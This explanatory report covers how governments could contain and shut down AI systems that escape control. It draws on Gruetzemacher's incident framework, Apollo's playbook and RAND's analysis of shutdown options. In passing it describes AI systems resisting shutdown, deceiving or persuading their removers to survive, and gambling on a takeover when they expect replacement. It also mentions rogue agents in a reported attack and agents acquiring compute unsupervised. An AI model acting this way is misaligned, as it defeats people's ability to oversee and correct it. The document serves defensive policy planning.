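Legal authority to stop an AI is of little use without a practical way to do it. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) first asks whether people could regain control. If recovery would be possible but extremely costly, they need an emergency plan. If it would be impossible, no emergency plan can help, so they have to strengthen their defences beforehand until recovery becomes possible.

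Gruetzemacher divides the recoverable emergencies into accidents and adversarial cases. In an accident, many AI systems might react to one another too fast for people to intervene, as trading programs can in a stock market crash. Because the systems aren't resisting shutdown, an automatic circuit breaker can disconnect them and give people time to find the fault. Stock exchanges halt trading this way, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings pass a safe limit.

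An adversarial system works against the people trying to stop it. They need to plan a series of increasingly severe measures, with more senior officials authorising each step. They should keep each measure in place until they are confident that the danger has passed.

Both kinds of response have three classes of severity.

| Class | Escalation against an adversarial system | Circuit-breakers for an accident |
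|---|---|---|
| 0: no major limits on infrastructure | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems | Automatic off-switches; steps that need a person's approval |
| 1: serious limits on infrastructure | Cutting off networks or computing power; joint action with other governments | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; splitting up national networks |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Turning off power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

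Gruetzemacher thinks companies and regulators could install many circuit-breakers now without much political difficulty. Some small ones already exist. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt one AI agent or everything in a customer's account. The national and international versions are mostly proposals. Automatic breakers are a poor choice for the highest class, because a false alarm could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

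People using this plan have to know whether they face an accident or an adversary, but Gruetzemacher leaves detection to later work. Even after the attack was over, experts disagreed about whether the Hugging Face agents had gone rogue. It would be harder to tell during an emergency, especially if the company responsible had a commercial reason to call it an accident.

His rule for moving up a class is also risky. He suggests starting each class of containment once the incident has done roughly as much damage as the containment would. But Cortés had done little damage in Mexico when his local allies could still have destroyed his force. A government should instead compare the harm from a shutdown with the harm it expects if it does nothing, including harm that has not yet begun.

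Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook*, use different categories. They plotted 12 scenarios by how much harm each would cause and how hard it would be to stop, then sorted them into three groups. A deviation is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, while strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. Gruetzemacher's definition of loss of control leaves out most deviations, so a government would need other procedures for them. The Apollo scheme has no group for a takeover that people survive but that permanently ends their say over their future.

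The most drastic options might be harder to use than they sound. In a 2025 RAND paper that Gruetzemacher summarises, Michael Vermeer examined three ways to stop an AI system that had spread around the world: specialised AI tools, a global internet shutdown, and high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Vermeer found that a complete internet shutdown would be especially hard. An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to cover a large area would require a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, and could wreck the power supplies people need to live.

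Every option is harder to carry out across borders. The US government has no authority to shut down a data centre in China, and Gruetzemacher concludes that no country could manage a major incident alone unless it was willing to violate other countries' sovereignty.

### Making sure it cannot return

Cutting off a dangerous system does not get rid of it. Gruetzemacher warns that if people restore power and networks too early, they may face nearly the same threat as before. After an accident, the repair could be as simple as disabling whatever let the systems act together, then restarting them in a limited mode while engineers check them. But an adversarial system would have a reason to survive, and could try to deceive or persuade the people responsible for removing it.

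Vermeer suggested building another AI to hunt down the first. Gruetzemacher points out that the second AI would probably need about as much freedom as its target, so people would have another powerful system to control. Replacing the affected computers and networks altogether would be surer, but he doubts anyone would do that unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival.

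Stopping the AI is probably the least developed step. OpenAI said it locked away the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack, which it could do because the model was on its own computers. If a system had copies elsewhere, officials would need a reliable method to confirm that none remained, and Gruetzemacher's framework does not supply one. Without such a method, they would have to choose between keeping hospitals and shops disconnected and reconnecting them at a risk they could not measure.

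### Preparing for the damage of a shutdown

A long shutdown could interrupt deliveries of food and medicine as well as office work. Gruetzemacher argues that governments should prepare for this now, because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know people can get through it.

A simple calculation supports him. Let L be the damage from a takeover, C the damage from a shutdown, and p the chance that the takeover is really coming. If a shutdown would certainly prevent it, a leader who wants to minimise expected damage should order one when

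p × L > C, or p > C/L.

Suppose L is 100 and C is 20. The leader should then act if the chance of a takeover is above 20%. If food stores and backup power reduce C to 5, the leader should act above 5%. At a 10% chance, only the prepared leader would order the shutdown.

But at 10%, nine out of ten such shutdowns would be unnecessary. After two or three of them, the public might stop cooperating, much as Israeli commanders stopped believing David Elazar after the war he expected in May 1973 did not come. Preparation therefore makes better evidence more valuable, because it makes a mistaken shutdown tolerable enough for leaders to risk ordering one. The figures are invented, and a real shutdown might also fail.

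Gruetzemacher calls these preparations politically easier than slowing AI development. That is probably true of extra food stores, which are also useful in other disasters. Yet he says no government has acted on existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. He also wants experts to list every condition that keeps recovery possible, but admits it is unclear which organisation could manage a task that large.

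He hopes that good preparation would also deter AI systems by making a takeover harder to plan. This might influence a system that weighed its chances carefully, but one that expected its developers to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

### How long people will hold the switches

We have good reason to think people would have the means to stop a dangerous AI system. The largest systems need specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and buildings full of equipment, all of which people own and operate. People could cut off these supplies, as Britain cut off the Orange Free State's gunpowder, and AI systems cannot yet make their own chips or run their own power stations. No society in the earlier cases had this much control over what its opponent needed.

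Advanced AI systems run on many computers in different places, so shutting one down might require several companies to act at the same time. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid licence, Axios reports. Versions of the technology already exist, but engineers would have to make them much harder to bypass, and countries would have to agree to build them into every advanced chip. Chips already in use without such controls would keep working.

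Open-weight models weaken this advantage most directly. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computers, so the developer cannot later withdraw it. The AI Kill Switch Act as written would not apply to these models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill*, and the voluntary federal review appears to leave them out too. Open-weight models also have benefits, since researchers can study them and defenders can use them without a company's permission. But if one became dangerous, turning off the developer's data centres would not stop the copies running on other computers.

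AI systems could also acquire resources. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a warning from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, that agents could one day earn money and buy computing power without anyone controlling them. They would still depend on electricity and data centres, but their suppliers might not know who the customer was or want to lose the income.

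Robots that could repair power stations and make chips would further reduce people's control. Gruetzemacher suggests that robots should stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly renews their permission, and that power stations should keep physical off-switches that no computer command can override. Building in such limits now would be much cheaper than adding them to millions of machines later.

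Dependence on AI could make people unwilling to shut it down even if the switches still worked. In late 2026 most farms, hospitals and power stations could probably keep going without advanced AI, though some would work more slowly. If they come to need it every day, and the staff who knew the older methods leave, a shutdown will do far more damage. In the earlier calculation, raising C from 5 to 60 means that a leader should shut AI down only if a takeover is more than 60% likely, rather than more than 5%.

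Stix and colleagues recommend giving each AI system only the access it needs for its task, with extra care in areas such as critical infrastructure. They expect commercial and strategic pressure to widen that access until a single malfunction could cause loss of control. A hospital could resist some of this pressure by keeping a backup system and training its staff to work without AI, but it would have to pay for both every year, even if the emergency never came.
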